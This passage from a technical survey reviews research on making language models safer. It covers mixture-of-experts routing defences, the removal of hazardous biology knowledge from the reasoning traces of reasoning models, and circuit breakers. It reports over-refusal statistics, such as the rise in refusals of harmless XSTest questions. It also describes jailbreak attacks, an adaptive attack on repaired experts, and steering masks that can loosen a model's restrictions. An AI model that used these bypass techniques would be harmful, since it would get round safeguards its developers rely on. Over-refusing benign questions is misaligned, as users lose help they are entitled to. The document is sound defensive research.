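Liang and colleagues compared RASA with SteerMoE, a method from *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz et al., 2025). SteerMoE also finds experts by comparing paired inputs, but it switches them on or off while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. In the table, the harmlessness rate is averaged over three attacks, all used in RASA's training. The last column comes from XSTest, the set of harmless questions that sound alarming.

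| Model | Harmless replies under attack | MMLU | GSM8K | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B, original | 27% | 38% | 62% | 17% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, SteerMoE | 30% | 38% | 62% | 17% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, RASA | 99% | 42% | 71% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 6% | 74% | 94% | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, SteerMoE | 9% | 74% | 94% | 6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, RASA | 100% | 81% | 92% | 24% |

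SteerMoE gained about three points, far less than the improvement of up to 20% that Fayyaz and colleagues reported, perhaps because the attacks and models differed. RASA did much better on harmlessness, and its rates on OLMoE were only four or five points lower under a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gains in MMLU and GSM8K are probably not real improvements, since RASA's training contains no general-purpose data. They suggest these scores can move by several points for unrelated reasons.

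The main drawback is over-refusal. Qwen3 went from refusing one in twenty harmless questions to refusing about one in four, though Liang and colleagues call the increase modest. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters raised the rate much more, to between 50% and 97% on the same model.

On Mixtral-8x7B, which has eight large experts per layer, RASA made at least 97% of replies harmless and changed MMLU and GSM8K scores by no more than two points. The model refused about 19% of the XSTest questions. The paper does not compare RASA with SteerMoE on Mixtral.

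The Qwen3 results probably apply to ordinary answers rather than long reasoning. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a thinking mode, in which it writes a reasoning trace before answering, but the paper doesn't specify whether this was on. The paper's settings limit generation to 128 tokens, which would cut off most traces.

### Whether the repair is real

To find out whether safety depended on routing, Liang and colleagues made trained models process each prompt with the original model's expert choices. Zhu and colleagues had used a similar test to recover knowledge from an unlearned model. On OLMoE, full fine-tuning had made 99–100% of replies harmless, but the rate fell to 54–61% with the original routing. RASA's rate fell only from 100% to 94–96%. The original model's rates were 10–47%, so full fine-tuning had evidently corrected some experts, but much of its apparent safety came from the shortcut. On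 Mixtral, the original routing lowered the fully fine-tuned model's rate by about 40 percentage points.

They also moved expert weights between the original model and the RASA-trained one. Restoring the original weights of the experts RASA had repaired reduced the share of harmless replies from 100% to 31%, while restoring those of an equal number of random experts reduced it only to 92%. Putting just the repaired experts into the original model raised the share from 10% to 74%. RASA's protection is therefore mostly in the experts it trained. Training the routers alone did almost nothing. In two of the OLMoE runs, the model gave harmless replies to only 18% and 8% of the prompts from the attack used in training.

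It is less clear that the selection rule finds the experts responsible for the harm. When Liang and colleagues trained random experts in OLMoE against one attack, the model gave harmless replies to 96% and 84% of prompts from the two other attacks. With the selected experts, those rates were 18% and 20%. The model with randomly chosen experts refused 34% of the XSTest questions, compared with 12% for the model with selected experts, so selection seems to help more with avoiding needless refusals than with blocking attacks. They suspect that training random experts works by disturbing the routing, but they report the routing test only for full fine-tuning and RASA.

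Those low rates of 18% and 20% also weaken the paper's claim that protection carries over to new attacks. Across both models, RASA was trained on one attack and tested on another in twelve cases. The harmlessness rate rose in six and fell in six. Training on all three attacks did carry over to new harmful requests, with rates of 87–99% on OLMoE, but those requests used the same attacks as in training. An attack designed to get around the repaired experts succeeded in 12% of attempts, compared with 60% after full fine-tuning. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack on the smallest model.

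RASA also needs successful attacks to find the experts it repairs, whereas the main appeal of circuit breakers is that developers don't have to anticipate attacks.

### Keeping the original routes during fine-tuning

Customers often fine-tune a safe model for their own purposes, and SafeMoE addresses the loss of safety that can result. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, found that fine-tuning changes how an MoE model routes harmful requests, even when the training data are harmless. The further the routing drifted from the original, the more often the model gave unsafe replies.

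Kim and colleagues use "safety-critical experts" to mean experts that help the model refuse, so they want harmful requests to keep reaching them. Liang and colleagues use the same term for experts that are unusually active when the model complies, and RASA changes what its selected experts do.

Before fine-tuning, SafeMoE records the routing weights at the last token of each of 100 harmful instructions. Fine-tuning then proceeds as usual, except that once per pass through the data the trainer takes a few extra steps to reduce

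SafeMoE loss = average KL divergence between the original and current routing weights

The average covers all the instructions and layers. A temperature, τ, divides the router's scores before the router converts them into weights, and a low τ makes the largest weights count for more. With τ = 0.5, for example, weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 become about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. The loss then concentrates on the experts that the original model relied on most.

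In one test, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE on 5,000 examples of dialogue summarisation mixed with 500 harmful examples. Afterwards, the model gave unsafe replies to 62% of harmful requests, up from 0%. With SafeMoE, that rate was 5%, the summaries scored almost as well (48.9 against 49.3), and training took about 2% longer. The best of four defences designed for dense models left the rate at 13%.

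The researchers then fine-tuned five larger models on harmful examples alone:

| Model | Unsafe replies after ordinary fine-tuning | Unsafe replies with SafeMoE | Accuracy on MMLU-Redux, original model | Accuracy with SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 84% | 7% | 85.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67% | 4% | 89.6% | 88.8% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 83% | 2% | 83.3% | 81.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79% | 3% | 90.4% | 89.8% |
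| Mixtral-8x22B | 78% | 8% | 78.9% | 78.4% |

Accuracy fell most on gpt-oss-20b, although ordinary fine-tuning lowered that model's accuracy even more, to 77.5%. The paper notes that Qwen3 has a thinking mode, but its main results don't separate answers written with thinking from those written without it. It also doesn't measure over-refusal, so some of the safety could come from refusing too much.

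These tests used plain requests. When Liang and colleagues tried SafeMoE against their three attacks, only 34% of OLMoE's replies and 11% of Qwen3's were harmless on average. The two sets of results are compatible because SafeMoE keeps a model's original routing, so a prompt that drew a harmful reply from the original model will probably draw one from the protected model too.

SafeMoE computes its loss on routing weights, but it may also constrain hidden states. The router's scores will stay the same only if the relevant part of its input hidden state stays the same or the router changes to compensate. That could explain why SafeMoE still reduced unsafe replies from 58% to 2% when fine-tuning could change every weight in OLMoE. It may act somewhat like a retain loss for the internal states that lead to refusal.

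The two methods also point to different layers. In OLMoE, Kim and colleagues found the largest drift in the upper layers, and controlling only the top eight of the 16 layers worked about as well as controlling them all. Of the experts selected by RASA, 86–96% were in the bottom four layers and none were above the sixth. The measurements differ, since one compares two versions of a model and the other compares two kinds of prompt. Still, these papers don't show which layers a developer should control when adding routing control to a circuit breaker.

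### Steering the router while the model runs

RASA and SafeMoE both need training, which is slow if a developer's safety rules change often. te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MASCing*, instead add a fixed set of numbers, called a steering mask, to the router's scores. They train a small neural network to predict from those scores whether the model will behave safely. They then search for a mask that changes only a few scores but makes the network predict safe behavior, and apply it while the model reads the prompt.

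Across seven MoE models, masks raised the share of adversarial conversations that the models withstood from 52.5% to 83.9%. Against an attacker who knew about the mask and adapted to the replies, that share rose from 30.7% to 74.3%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 4.3 points, but those prompts were general reasoning tasks, which are less likely to provoke a mistaken refusal than XSTest's questions.

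Masks improve safety by choosing different experts and, by design, leave the unsafe ones unchanged, which RASA treats as a fault. This approach can make sense for a developer who serves the model and controls its routers, but it offers much less for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs it can remove the mask. A different mask can also loosen a model's restrictions, as te Lintelo and colleagues showed.

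### Serving the model with fewer experts

An operator can make an MoE model faster by having it use fewer experts per token than it did in training. This takes a one-line change in common serving software, and dense models don't have the option. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested how it affects refusal in nine MoE models, using about two-thirds of the usual number of experts per token.

Under one standard adversarial prompt, the share of harmful replies rose from 46.6% to 65.0% on Qwen1.5-MoE, from 24.2% to 33.7% on OLMoE and from 43.6% to 50.2% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points, so the usual checks would have missed the problem. But Qwen3-30B-A3B, in a version without a thinking mode, became slightly safer, and gpt-oss-20b, set to a low level of reasoning, hardly changed. Qwen1.5-MoE also showed no net change on plain harmful requests.

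How much dropping experts harms a model's safety seems to depend largely on whether the model rescales the weights of its chosen experts. Suppose the router gives two experts weights of 0.5 and 0.4, and the operator drops the second. If the model rescales weights to sum to 1, the remaining expert's weight rises from 0.56 to 1, and the total stays the same. Without rescaling, the remaining expert's weight stays at 0.5, and the total falls from 0.9 to 0.5. All five models without rescaling became significantly less safe at some level of reduction. Of the four with rescaling, only Qwen3 did, and only with two of its eight experts left, when its accuracy had also collapsed.

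Most of the damage arose while the model was reading the prompt and writing its first few tokens. On Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 replies that turned harmful already differed from the original reply at the first token. Removing experts had moved the hidden state at the end of the prompt along the refusal direction, towards where it would be for a harmless request. Moving it back removed 97% of the increase at the first token on Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% on OLMoE. This is direct evidence that changing which experts run can alter the hidden states that safety depends on.

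The proposed remedy, SafeStart, uses all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, then switches to fewer. On the three affected models, the rate of harmful replies ended slightly below the original rate or within 1.3 percentage points of it. At moderate loads, SafeStart kept at least 85% of the speed gained by using fewer experts. On 889 requests not used to design it, the rate of harmful replies was still 0.6 to 2.6 points above the original.

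SafeStart protects a model that decides whether to refuse in its opening words. When an adversarial prompt dictated those words, SafeStart did worse on one model than using fewer experts throughout, with an increase of 12.5 points instead of 6.8. A circuit breaker may have a similar problem, because it is meant to interrupt a harmful reply after the opening, when SafeStart would already have reduced the number of experts. The paper doesn't test circuit breakers, but a developer who trained one with eight experts per token couldn't assume that it would still work with five.

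### Hidden states, routing and expert weights

Unlike rerouting, none of these methods computes its loss on hidden states:

| Method | What it changes | What guides the change |
|---|---|---|
| RASA | Weights of selected experts, then the routers | Refusal text, then routing weights |
| SafeMoE | Any weights that fine-tuning can change | Routing weights on harmful requests |
| SteerMoE | Which experts run | How often each expert is active on paired inputs |
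| MASCing | Router scores on the prompt | A small network's prediction of behavior |
| SafeStart | Number of experts per token | Position in the prompt or reply |

The results are evidence against representation rerouting transferring unchanged to MoE models, but only by analogy. They show that full fine-tuning, the standard form of refusal training, achieved much of its apparent safety on OLMoE and Mixtral through routing. Representation rerouting uses a different loss, but training could still rely on routing in the same way. The tests also covered models of at most 47 billion parameters for RASA and 141 billion for SafeMoE, well short of frontier MoE models.

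These results support redesign more strongly, because RASA's protection largely survived a return to the original routing. But RASA trains ordinary refusals, so its success could equally mean that MoE models need better refusal training and don't need a representation-level loss.

A redesigned circuit breaker could combine parts of both training methods by applying the rerouting loss to selected experts while the routers are frozen, then correcting the routing in a separate step. RASA's correction wouldn't transfer directly, because it compares adversarial prompts with refused ones, and a harmful reply has no refused counterpart to match token by token. The original model's routing on the same text, which SafeMoE uses, would be a simpler reference. Matching it would keep harmful text on the experts that originally handled it, so training would have to change what those experts produce.

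## Removing hazardous knowledge from reasoning traces

Long reasoning traces cause problems for representation losses even in dense models, which have no expert routing. Most of the evidence again comes from research on unlearning.

### Two targets

A chat model may answer a multiple-choice virology question with a single letter, so if training makes it pick the wrong one, the reader learns nothing. A reasoning model first writes several paragraphs recalling facts and comparing the options, and a reader can learn a good deal from this trace even when the final letter is wrong.

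The trace also affects the answer, because the model generates the answer with the trace in its context. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) used a distilled reasoning model that had memorised facts about 200 fictional authors, along with traces that used those facts. They trained the model to reply that it didn't know, but left the traces out of the loss. On a scale where 1 means complete forgetting, the answers scored 0.92 and the traces 0.08. With gradient ascent, training on the traces alone caused more forgetting in both traces and answers than training on the answers alone. These results come from the smallest of three forget sets, and the losses act on output text rather than on internal representations. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar leakage in reasoning models that also process images.

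A developer also has to preserve the model's ability to reason about everything else, but the encyclopedia text in RMU's usual retain set contains no examples of such reasoning.

### What RMU left in the trace

*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan et al., 2025) applied RMU to two dense models that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama and a 14-billion-parameter model based on Qwen. The hazardous set was biology articles, and the test came from the WMDP benchmark.

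RMU reduced final-answer accuracy about as well as it does on chat models. Accuracy fell from 61.8% to 30.7% on the 8B model and from 75.7% to 30.6% on the 14B model. Guessing would give 25%. But 19.7% of the 8B model's reasoning traces and 31.2% of the 14B model's still leaked relevant content. In one sample, the 8B model argued for the correct option, C, in its trace and then answered A.

Before unlearning, the leakage rates were 72.5% and 86.5%, so RMU removed roughly two-thirds or more of the leakage, even though its training text contained no reasoning traces. This partly supports the optimistic view. A model's hidden states when it reads an article seem similar enough to its hidden states when it reasons about the same subject that a loss applied to the former also affects the latter.

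The effect on reasoning was larger in the 14B model than in the 8B model. Wang and colleagues tested reasoning with AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition for school students), MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). The 8B model lost about seven points on AIME and three on GPQA, and its MATH-500 score didn't fall. The 14B model lost 20 points on AIME, 21 on MATH-500 and nearly 10 on GPQA.

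### How the judge defines a leak

To measure leakage, Wang and colleagues gave o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, each question with its correct answer and the trace. The judge assigned the trace to one of four categories:

| Category | What the trace contains | Leak? |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Repetition, irrelevant content or unrelated reasoning | No |
| C2 | Additional facts or inferences relevant to the question or answer | Yes |
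| C3 | Correct elimination of at least one wrong option | Yes |
| C4 | Direct or indirect support for, or analysis of, the correct answer | Yes |

The leakage rate is the share of traces in C2, C3 or C4.

This scale doesn't correct for lucky guesses. A model that had forgotten virology but still argued for one of the four options at random would support the correct one a quarter of the time, so at least 25% of its traces would count as leaks. It would also eliminate some wrong options by chance. The 8B model's rate of 19.7% is below that level, so RMU must have made many of its traces uninformative or noncommittal, and the remaining leaks are weak evidence of how much the model still knew. A rate near zero is likely only if the model stops discussing the options and instead says it doesn't know or writes nonsense.

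### Why suppressing the trace failed

The simplest remedy is to prevent the model from writing a trace. A technique called ZeroThink starts every response with an empty trace, which should make the model go straight to its answer. Combined with RMU, this lowered leakage only to 18.9% on the 8B model and 27.5% on the 14B model. Wang and colleagues explain that an empty trace can suppress reasoning in mathematics and coding but gives little control in subjects such as biology, where an answer often needs less reasoning. In their samples, the model reasoned after the marker that closes the trace, in the space meant for the answer.

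Skipping the trace can even undo apparent forgetting. Yoon and colleagues trained one model to refuse questions about the fictional authors. After four passes through the data, the model seemed to have forgotten them completely when it reasoned normally. But when the researchers forced an empty or very short trace, its replies still overlapped heavily with the answers it had seemed to forget. The model could evidently produce those answers without the reasoning that the training had disrupted.

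Wang and colleagues also tried penalising reflection words such as "wait", "but" and "however", which reasoning models use when they reconsider a step. They added the log-probability of these words to the loss to make them less likely. Leakage hardly changed on the 8B model, at 19.6%, and fell to 28.3% on the 14B model. They applied the penalty after short pieces of hazardous text, whereas a model tends to write these words after reasoning for some time. The penalty also lowered MATH-500 scores by about six points on both models compared with RMU alone, presumably because a model uses the same words to check its mathematics.

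### The R2MU objective

Wang and colleagues then put the traces themselves into the loss. Their method, R2MU, stands for reasoning-aware representation misdirection for unlearning:

R2MU loss = RMU loss + α × trace loss + β × reasoning loss

The RMU loss is the usual one, including its retain term. The other two are

trace loss = average of ‖h(rᵢ) − c·u‖² over the traces on hazardous text

reasoning loss = average of ‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖² over the mathematical traces

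For the trace loss, the trainer cuts each hazardous passage into N equal segments, adds the marker that starts a reasoning trace to each one, and has the model generate a trace rᵢ from segment i. Training pushes the hidden states on that trace, h(rᵢ), toward c·u, the same random target that RMU uses for the passage itself. The harmful set therefore includes the model's own reasoning about hazardous text as well as human-written articles.

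The reasoning loss works like RMU's retain loss, but r is a worked solution from LIMO, a set of math problems with traces distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

The last two terms can conflict. Suppose the random target is (8, 6), and the word "wait" has the hidden state (3, 4) in both a virology trace and a mathematics trace. Moving both states to the target would reduce the trace loss from 29 to 0 but raise the reasoning loss from 0 to 29. Training can reduce both losses to 0 only if the surrounding text gives the two occurrences different hidden states.

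The table compares R2MU with RMU, and with a version that leaves out the reasoning loss:

| Model and method | Leaking traces | Hazardous questions correct | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 72.5% | 61.8% | 33.3% | 86.0% | 38.9% | 53.0% |
| 8B, RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 26.0% | 86.4% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| 8B, R2MU without reasoning loss | 1.0% | 32.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45.6% |
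| 8B, R2MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 33.3% | 84.2% | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| 14B, original | 86.5% | 75.7% | 53.3% | 93.8% | 50.0% | 73.4% |
| 14B, RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 72.9% | 40.5% | 68.2% |
| 14B, R2MU without reasoning loss | 0.8% | 31.0% | 6.7% | 26.2% | 17.7% | 68.2% |
| 14B, R2MU | 0% | 30.7% | 50.0% | 91.0% | 48.0% | 68.4% |

R2MU nearly eliminated measured leakage and kept most of the original reasoning scores. Without the training loss term for reasoning, the 8B model got every question wrong on all three reasoning tests. Its MMLU score was still within a point of the full method's, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed the failure. Protecting mathematical traces also preserved performance on GPQA, so the benefit extended at least somewhat beyond mathematics.

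The terms' weights, α and β, needed tuning. With α at 1, raising β from 0.25 to 1 increased the 8B model's MATH-500 score from 40.0% to 84.2%. Large values of α also damaged reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also trained the models on STAR-1, a set of about a thousand safety prompts with reasoning traces, which is closer to what a circuit breaker is for. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the share of safe replies rose from 51.7% to 84.0% on the 8B model and from 60.1% to 85.8% on the 14B model, compared with 63.6% and 69.8% under RMU. Average reasoning scores stayed within about one point of the original models' scores. They didn't measure over-refusal, and a classifier would probably label a garbled reply as safe. They left resistance to adversarial attacks and further fine-tuning to future work.

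### Forgetting or collapse

The sample traces from R2MU are mostly fragments such as "wait", "no" and "I think", with no sentence about the question. The judge's instructions classify such text as C1, the only category that counts as success. We would expect leakage rates like R2MU's 0–1% from a model that has stopped reasoning about the subject.

In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) measured this failure directly and called it reasoning collapse. They applied R2MU to the fictional-author task and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify the replies. A distilled Llama-8B model leaked nothing after R2MU, but 95% to 100% of its replies were incoherent, depending on how many authors it had to forget. On a distilled Qwen-7B model, 90.7% of the replies that didn't leak were incoherent. Many traces fell into loops and never reached an answer, including one that repeated a full stop a thousand times.

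These rates may overstate the problem. Maccoby and Wang kept the settings that had worked best on a different task, WMDP, and started from a public Llama model that had already memorised the authors. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) reports that, before any unlearning, this model scored 0% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and about chance on MMLU, while the distilled model it came from had scored 61.6% and 53.2%. A loss that keeps hidden states near their starting point can't preserve skills that the starting model has already lost.

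Li, Chen and Ding trained a healthier model on the same authors. R2MU then kept GSM8K accuracy between 49% and 57%, compared with 61.7% before unlearning, but much of the forgotten material remained in the traces. They also tried to remove facts about real public figures that the distilled Llama-8B model already knew:

| Result for the Llama-8B model | Original | R2MU | CiPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on facts to forget | 80.0% | 34.9% | 31.8% |
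| Trace leakage score | 79.5% | 45.4% | 44.5% |
| Accuracy on facts to keep | 79.1% | 70.4% | 81.5% |

CiPO, their own method, uses losses on output text to train the model to prefer a coherent trace that leads to a different answer. It leaked about as much in the traces as R2MU did but preserved more of the facts the model was meant to keep. On DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a more recent distilled model, R2MU eliminated explicit reasoning and cut accuracy on those facts from 77.8% to 25.9%.

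R2MU therefore doesn't always cause collapse. But in these experiments it never both stopped most leaks and left the model's reasoning about the forgotten subject coherent. Incoherence may be acceptable in a circuit breaker for a chat model, but it is a bigger problem in a reasoning model, which can use up its whole output limit on nonsense. Users who ask harmless questions related to the hazardous subject may also get nonsense.

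### Correcting the trace while the model runs

Maccoby and Wang's method, REDaCT, does not change the model's weights. A small text classifier with 125 million parameters checks the trace sentence by sentence, using the question and up to two earlier sentences as context. The system cuts the trace at the first leak, inserts a short sequence of learned vectors instead of words, and has the model continue from there. If the classifier finds another leak, the system can repeat the process, up to three times.

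The trainer learns the vectors in advance by minimising

refusal loss + max(0, 5 − leak loss) + max(0, retain loss − 1)

Each loss is high when the model gives a low probability to a particular continuation. The first term makes a coherent admission of ignorance likely. The second penalises the vectors until the leaking continuation is improbable enough, which happens when the leak loss reaches 5. If the leak loss is 3, the penalty is 2. The third term helps to avoid collapse by keeping ordinary reasoning about other authors from becoming too unlikely.

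With REDaCT, the Llama model leaked nothing in its final answers, refused coherently on every forgotten question, and kept its utility score within 0.016 of the original 0.787. R2MU lowered that score to between 0.549 and 0.585. REDaCT added 5.9% to response time on forgotten questions and 0.8% on others.

Maccoby and Wang trained the vectors on the same questions they used in the main test, which made that test favourable. When they asked new, indirect questions about the same fictional authors, final answers still leaked nothing, although 7.1% of replies collapsed on the smallest forget set. Hazardous knowledge is probably a harder problem, because there is no list of dangerous biology facts for a classifier to learn, as there is for fictional authors. Maccoby and Wang also acknowledge that a leak spread across several sentences may be harder to find.

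REDaCT is evidence for the view that other tools should replace representation-level training, though like other separate monitors it does little for open-weight models.

### What the trace measurements can establish

Some metrics give better scores to collapsed output. Yoon and colleagues match each sentence of a reference trace with the most similar sentence in the model's trace and average the similarities. A lower average is taken as a sign of more forgetting. This method detects knowledge that reappears in a different order, but it also gives a very good score to a row of full stops, which resembles nothing in the reference. On one question, R2MU's punctuation scored 0.88 for dissimilarity, while REDaCT's coherent refusal scored 0.35 because it repeated the harmless opening of the reference trace. Maccoby and Wang found the same reversal on 96.2% of 400 prompts.

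A second problem concerns what a leak reveals about the model's weights. If the answer no longer contains a fact but the trace does, it is tempting to conclude that the trace exposes knowledge hidden in the weights. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, tested that inference. They taught a distilled Qwen-7B model short biographies of 60 fictional authors, with traces that restated each biography. They then applied NPO to the answers only. For each author, they gave the model the first six words of a distinctive phrase and checked whether the whole phrase appeared in the trace and in the answer:

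gap = share of traces with the phrase − share of answers with the phrase

After the longest training run, the phrase appeared in 83% of traces and 60% of answers, a gap of 23 points. Li, Fan and Zhuang then replaced each trace with a short neutral sentence, without changing the weights. The share of answers containing the phrase fell by 23 points as well, to 37%. With an empty trace, it fell to 20%.

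In a repeat with a different random seed, the gap was 18 points, but the neutral sentence raised the answer rate from 68% to 100%. The weights were the same before and after each replacement, so the answer rate depends heavily on the text that precedes the answer and can't directly measure what the weights store.

The gap can also depend on formatting. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a distilled Llama-8B model, at least 60% of its outputs lacked the marker that closes the trace. Their software treated all the text in those outputs as the answer, which gave a gap of −92 points, whereas treating it as the trace would have given +92.

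Li, Fan and Zhuang conclude that the gap neither establishes hidden memorisation nor rules it out. Low recall doesn't prove removal either. In the first Qwen run, they supplied the correct words of each phrase one at a time and checked the model's preferred next token. That token was correct at least 90% of the time, even when the model seldom wrote the phrase unaided. They treat this as a consistency check because they didn't compare the result with unrelated phrases.

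The audit has a narrow scope because NPO did not directly target the traces and the software looked for exact phrases. RMU can change the hidden states behind a trace even if no trace appears in training, and R2MU targets those states explicitly. The o3-mini judge also assesses meaning, so exact wording matters less. Li, Fan and Zhuang leave tests of R2MU to future work.

The finding that reasoning traces can contain hazardous information missing from the final answers still holds after the audit. If a trace identifies the correct option, the reader has that information, wherever in the model it came from. But this does not show that the leakage rate measures how much hazardous knowledge remains in the weights, or that R2MU's near-zero rate means the knowledge is gone.

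The result on the reasoning loss is more reliable because it is based on mathematics and science scores and doesn't depend on the leakage judge. It supports the redesign view on one point, that a retain set for a reasoning model needs reasoning traces. The evidence for adding traces to the harmful set is weaker. Adding them clearly suppresses readable leaks, but a convincing test would count incoherent traces separately and compare the rest with traces from a model that never learned the hazardous material.

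## Rerouting harmful reasoning in long chains of thought

The unlearning experiments tried to remove knowledge from reasoning models, whereas a circuit breaker has to stop a model from using knowledge it still has. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) trained circuit breakers on four dense reasoning models as a baseline for their own method. The circuit breakers clearly helped on only one of the four.

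### Circuit breakers on four reasoning models

DeepSeek distilled three of the four models from R1, one based on Llama (R1-8B) and two on Qwen (R1-7B and R1-14B). The fourth, OpenThinker-7B, is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that was also trained on long reasoning traces. Li and colleagues trained adapters on each model for 300 steps and applied the loss at every fifth layer, instead of at two layers as in the original recipe. They then gave the models three lists of requests and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the replies.

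The three safety columns show the share of replies that were harmful. This includes the XSTest column, although other papers use XSTest to measure over-refusal. SafeChain fine-tunes a model on about 50,000 harmful prompts paired with safe, reasoned replies. SafeReAct is Li and colleagues' own method.

| Model | Training | JailbreakBench | AdvBench | XSTest | GSM8K accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
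| R1-8B (Llama) | None | 33% | 29% | 8% | 88% | 81% |
| | Circuit breakers | 2% | 5% | 16% | 85% | 79% |
| | SafeChain | 27% | 8% | 9% | 63% | 66% |
| | SafeReAct | 0% | 1% | 2% | 87% | 80% |
| R1-7B (Qwen) | None | 45% | 29% | 27% | 92% | 83% |
| | Circuit breakers | 47% | 40% | 12% | 92% | 82% |
| | SafeChain | 8% | 5% | 7% | 71% | 70% |
| | SafeReAct | 1% | 0% | 5% | 91% | 81% |
| OpenThinker-7B (Qwen) | None | 43% | 28% | 19% | 93% | 78% |
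| | Circuit breakers | 41% | 27% | 20% | 85% | 73% |
| | SafeChain | 9% | 8% | 10% | 79% | 69% |
| | SafeReAct | 0% | 0% | 4% | 91% | 76% |
| R1-14B (Qwen) | None | 23% | 21% | 8% | 94% | 85% |
| | Circuit breakers | 17% | 20% | 4% | 86% | 82% |
| | SafeChain | 7% | 7% | 5% | 81% | 75% |
| | SafeReAct | 0% | 1% | 2% | 94% | 84% |

On R1-8B, circuit breakers removed most of the harmful replies on two of the three lists and lowered accuracy by two or three points, so long reasoning alone doesn't defeat the method. On R1-7B, however, harmful replies to AdvBench rose from 29% to 40%. R1-14B gave six fewer harmful replies on JailbreakBench, but that list has only 100 requests, so the difference could be chance. Li and colleagues put the loss of reasoning ability on OpenThinker-7B and R1-14B at nearly 10%. The table shows that both models lost eight points on GSM8K, while on MATH-500 OpenThinker-7B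 lost five and R1-14B lost three.

### Whether the training data explain the failure

Li and colleagues suspect that the Llama-based model's replies resembled the ready-made harmful answers in the circuit-breaker data, while the Qwen-based models write so differently that training on those answers had little effect. They don't test this hypothesis.

The hypothesis is plausible, since a set of finished answers contains nothing like the trace a reasoning model writes first. But if it were right, the Qwen-based models should have changed very little, and two of them lost eight points on GSM8K. Training evidently changed those models without making them safer.

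If the harmful set is the problem, a developer could fix it by training each model on harmful traces it wrote itself. Li and colleagues didn't try this. The nearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning that rewards output text. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models to recover after their reasoning had turned unsafe. During training, a guard model labels each token of the trace as safe or unsafe. When it finds two unsafe tokens in a row, the trainer cuts the trace at the first unsafe token and stores the fragment. The model later continues from that fragment and earns a reward if it ends with a safe answer. An earlier method, RECAP, does much the same with fixed fragments from outside the model.

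The table gives the share of safe replies to adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak:

| Model | RECAP (fixed fragments) | Self-ReSET (the model's own fragments) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-8B (Llama) | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| R1-7B (Qwen) | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.2% | 95.1% |

Outside data worked nearly as well as the model's own on Llama and much worse on the two Qwen models, as one would expect from Li and colleagues' explanation. The parallel is imperfect, though, because R1-7B did slightly better with the fixed fragments on HarmBench's plain requests (86.9% against 85.1%), whereas circuit breakers failed on lists of harmful requests like these. Self-ReSET also keeps replacing its fragments as the model changes, so the two methods differ in more than who wrote the text.

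R2MU offers some further support, because it applied a hidden-state loss to a model's own traces and suppressed readable leaks in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-based model. But rerouting had already done poorly on Qwen-2.5-7B, a chat model that writes no trace. The mismatch between traces and finished answers can't explain that result, so something else about Qwen models may be involved.

Poor settings are another possible explanation. In Li and colleagues' runs, SafeChain cut R1-7B's MATH-500 score from 83% to 70%. When Zhang and colleagues used SafeChain as a baseline for Self-ReSET, the same model's score fell only from 91.0% to 89.7%. If Li and colleagues' SafeChain baseline was unusually weak, their circuit breakers may have been too. Self-generated traces would probably help on Qwen models, but the evidence doesn't show that they would be enough. A direct test would be to train one Llama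 and one Qwen model with the same rerouting loss, first on the standard harmful set and then on each model's own traces.

### The masking hypothesis

SafeReAct rests on the idea that reasoning training masks a model's earlier safety mechanisms without removing them. A harmful request triggers the strong new habit of reasoning towards an answer before the weaker habit of refusing can take effect.

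Li and colleagues first tried to restore refusals with prompts alone. Adding a few refusal examples to the prompt lowered R1-7B's harmful replies on AdvBench from 29% to 1%, but it also lowered the model's GSM8K score from 92% to 81%. Two other safety prompts showed the same trade-off, which made the researchers suspect that reasoning and refusal compete.

They then deleted the weights most closely tied to reasoning. To find them, they gave each weight a score:

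importance = |weight| × norm of the inputs that reach it

Li and colleagues scored each weight's importance for a kind of text by multiplying its absolute value by the norm of its inputs. A weight of −0.5 with an input norm of 4 scores 2, so it matters more than a weight of 1.5 with an input norm of 1, which scores 1.5. They then deleted the weights that scored in the top 40% on reasoning problems but not in the top 30% on safety examples. Both R1-7B and R1-8B became clearly safer, while deleting a random 20% of the weights made almost no difference.

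In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also report that the R1-distilled models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters were much safer on WildJailbreak when they had to answer without a reasoning trace. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the models must have kept some ability to refuse.

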